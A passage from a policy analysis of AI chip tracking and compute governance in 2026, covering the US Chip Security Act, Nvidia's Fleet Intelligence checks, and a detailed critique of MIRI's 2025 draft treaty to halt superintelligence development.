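The Chip Security Act, an American bill, is the closest attempt to put such tracking into law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, two months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. The advocacy arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety supported it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text leaves the department a wide choice of mechanisms. Location checks by signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's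 site. The department need only require one type, so it could satisfy the law without any tracking in the chip itself.

Rehman, who has no legal training, criticizes the audits and the deadline. The audits are only "periodic", and Rehman thinks inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before they arrive. This is a fair criticism, though Commerce could still choose random visits when it writes the rules. Rehman also objects that the deadline is longer than in the May 2025 version, and assumes the change came from lobbying, mainly by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, which objected to the bill.

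The committee's text also tells Commerce to use techniques that are already "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Read literally, this favours existing techniques over the more secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart thought was still years away. The core requirement is also narrower than compute security, because it covers finding diverted chips but does not oblige manufacturers to make chips that switch themselves off or refuse to join a cluster.

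The Chip Security Act is a national export control that the United States would impose on its own companies and their foreign customers, not a step in an international agreement. It would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips or chips that stay in American data centres. It also would not limit anyone's training runs or give other countries inspection rights. A treaty could use the bill's records and technology, but other governments would have to agree to both.

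### Nvidia's position and the defence bill

On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an account from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and sponsor of the House bill. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This undercuts any claim by industry opponents that companies cannot comply, but it doesn't show that the tracking would resist a skilled attack, which is a much harder test.

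On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would itself require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It estimates location from data sent by the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites and apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide, 박 reports.

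Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each had the computing power of two H100s, 100,000 would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate for May 2026. The new requirement will raise that share, but it applies to only one kind of customer, so a smuggler could avoid it by buying through another kind of company.

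Nvidia acted under pressure. Lawmakers were investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on an export-control list a week earlier. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that Fleet Intelligence helps to detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China.

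Congress was preparing to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The plan dates from the summer and includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Both target a superpower, so the package goes well beyond the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states.

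Beijing denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That is a poor start for the cooperation Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. But it is weaker evidence of how China would respond to tracking alone, since the other two bills would hurt China more.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the final approval they needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior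 Democrat, backs all three bills and wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep another export bill out of the defence package. This time both parties' leaders on the committee supported the bills, and Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The tracking requirement was therefore likely to become law, but on 4 December there was still no final text. If the final text kept the March deadline, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to decide what kind of tracking to require.

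## MIRI's 2025 draft treaty and the objections to it

MIRI's draft treaty would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, including those in American data centres, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The Chip Security Act would only help the US government find some of the chips that American companies export. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each. All four authors work at MIRI, and Scher also co-wrote the 2024 report on verification.

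The draft appeared two months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They called for a treaty to gather powerful chips into monitored sites, and suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 outside those sites. The draft turns that proposal into legal text, with a threshold of 16 chips.

### The limits on training

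The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips and check their use. In an emergency, its director could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that much. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

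Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The draft is inconsistent about runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Article IV requires a developer to report the run, provide the code and data, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, but Scher and colleagues describe the rule in their notes as "reporting but not approval". That phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft. In a 2026 conference version with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the coalition must both approve and monitor these runs, and MIRI's 2026 summary also describes approval by both inspectors.

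The difference matters to developers because, if approval is necessary, a Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run at an American university, and an American inspector could block one in Shanghai. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

### One chip under the treaty

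Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a data centre in Ohio. Monitors would follow the chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. The Technical Body would need 14 days' notice of the shipment and would have to approve it, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The Body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to countries outside the treaty.

The chip would go to a site that the American government had declared and that inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Its serial number would go in a register, which each government would update at least every 90 days. Governments would have 120 days to find every existing covered chip cluster, meaning any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners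 of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

Inspectors would then check continuously that nobody used the chip for banned training, using the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024. If those methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chip off. A broken chip would count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction.

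Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

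That precedent covers inspections but not trade. Article VI has a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to non-members, and even a sale between members needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. If the article is taken literally, TSMC could not buy another machine from ASML unless Beijing agreed. Taiwan would probably want an exemption before it admitted the inspectors.

### The 16-chip threshold

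Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak eight-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sixteen of them would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶:

time to 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

time to 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the level that requires approval in a week, but would need two years for a banned run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold. Larger clusters reach the limit much sooner, but they are also easier to find:

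| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of detection | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy, from satellite images and power use | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Fairly easy, by the same means | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain; satellites help only a little | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard; depends on sales records and informants | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard | Year 2 |

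The last row does not fit Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years. A cluster of 50 chips could finish a banned run in under eight months, long before that search ended.

A cheater could also combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Ten sites with 16 chips each would need about 72 days if they could train together without losing speed. The draft forbids this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors would not routinely visit such small sites, and none of the ten would look unusual from outside. Today's methods for training across sites would lose some speed over ordinary internet connections, and the draft would restrict research into better methods.

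### Why MIRI would also restrict research

A fixed limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate as the 2024 report, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, three times what DeepSeek-V3 took. To keep the same ceiling on ability, the coalition would have to cut the limit to a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

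The chip threshold would have to fall as well, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years and to about a fifth of one after four. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI, so inspectors would by then have to monitor home computers. A single advance can also bring sudden progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

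Article VIII would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

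The obvious objection is that restricting research would harm science and limit researchers' freedom. Scher and colleagues grant that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", but reply that AI would otherwise keep advancing through better algorithms alone. Chip controls would not prevent this, so governments would have to monitor people instead. According to early research that MIRI's team has cited, researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s.

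To enforce the draft treaty's ban on certain AI research, inspectors might interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues at MIRI put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and think that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. The MIRI team also has not yet precisely defined the restricted research, so it is hard to judge how many people the ban would affect.

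Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence, possibly a group of ten people or fewer, could gain unrivalled power. This argument should persuade people who think companies could control a superintelligence, but it fits less well with MIRI's own view that nobody could control one built with present methods. On that view, the better defence is that surveillance of researchers is a smaller harm than extinction.

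### Hidden chips and secret projects

Some critics ask why governments should hunt for existing chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand hidden H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, thirty times the limit.

The number of chips already outside official channels is much larger than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Governments would use sales records and undercover operations to find such chips, and could pay owners to hand them in. A member of MIRI's team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring, though the number would shrink as chips wore out.

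Even 10,000 chips could exceed the limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, so exceeding it would not be an immediate catastrophe. But in a year the same chips could perform 300 times the permitted amount of computation. If the guess is right, chip tracking alone could not stop a government that had hidden chips before the treaty began. The treaty would then depend on somebody discovering the government's AI project, or on the project lacking the necessary researchers.

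Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each run their own checks. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 times a year in each country. The inspection would take place within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval.

Challenge inspections require the consent of every Council member, which is a serious flaw. China or the United States could veto an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would have to rely on its spies and the threat of force.

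### Enforcement

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence may act against them, even if they have not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. It must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent.

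The other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. This would make the threat more predictable than under MAIM, where each state decides for itself which projects to sabotage. But a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The hardest case would be a breakout by the United States or China. The other would have to attack a nuclear power and trust it to keep its promise not to retaliate while it was breaking the rest of the treaty.

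A state could also withdraw openly. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters, but a government determined to build superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues considered proposing that all AI chips be destroyed, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI models.

### China's own chips

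Some of China's chip production is outside the concentrated supply chain that makes chips easy to count. Under Article VI, China would have to admit monitors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and any factory that monitors could not check would have to stop making AI chips.

For now, China's production is a small part of the problem. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. But the treaty's limits are so low that even a factory that is minor by world standards could supply enough chips for a banned training run.

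China might also object to Article VIII, which restricts advances in chipmaking. The draft leaves unclear whether this restriction covers catching up with TSMC. If it does, the treaty would make China's disadvantage permanent. If it doesn't, China could expand its production of advanced chips while the treaty was in force, though the Executive Council could cap the total. Chinese negotiators would probably raise the question early.

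### Political will in 2026

Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often absent until a crisis or public pressure suddenly creates it. The events of 2026 give some support to both statements.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company and its competitors had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to keep AI from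 fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The evaluators resemble the auditors that MIRI would place in former AI companies. But Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast", whereas MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. His essays show that at least one industry leader will accept limits on the speed of progress, but the treaty would demand much more.

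In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues want to build on that agreement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

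On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

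These steps resemble the start of the path Scher and colleagues propose. In their first stage, the two leaders jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and both countries begin to track chips and share limited information. The second stage adds secure communication channels and confidential reports on powerful AI systems and their data centres. Negotiations on limits and chip inspections come only in the third. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced a promise about military AI and a channel for incidents, but no joint count of chips and no limit on training. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

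The 2025 draft could become inadequate if governments delay, because it limits training but mostly leaves inference alone. Scher and colleagues justified this by noting that, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. If models can do a large part of AI research, people could use permitted inference to find better algorithms, and inspectors would have to check what each model was working on. Amodei's proposed speed limit suggests that he thinks this danger is close. Governments would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections the longer they waited.
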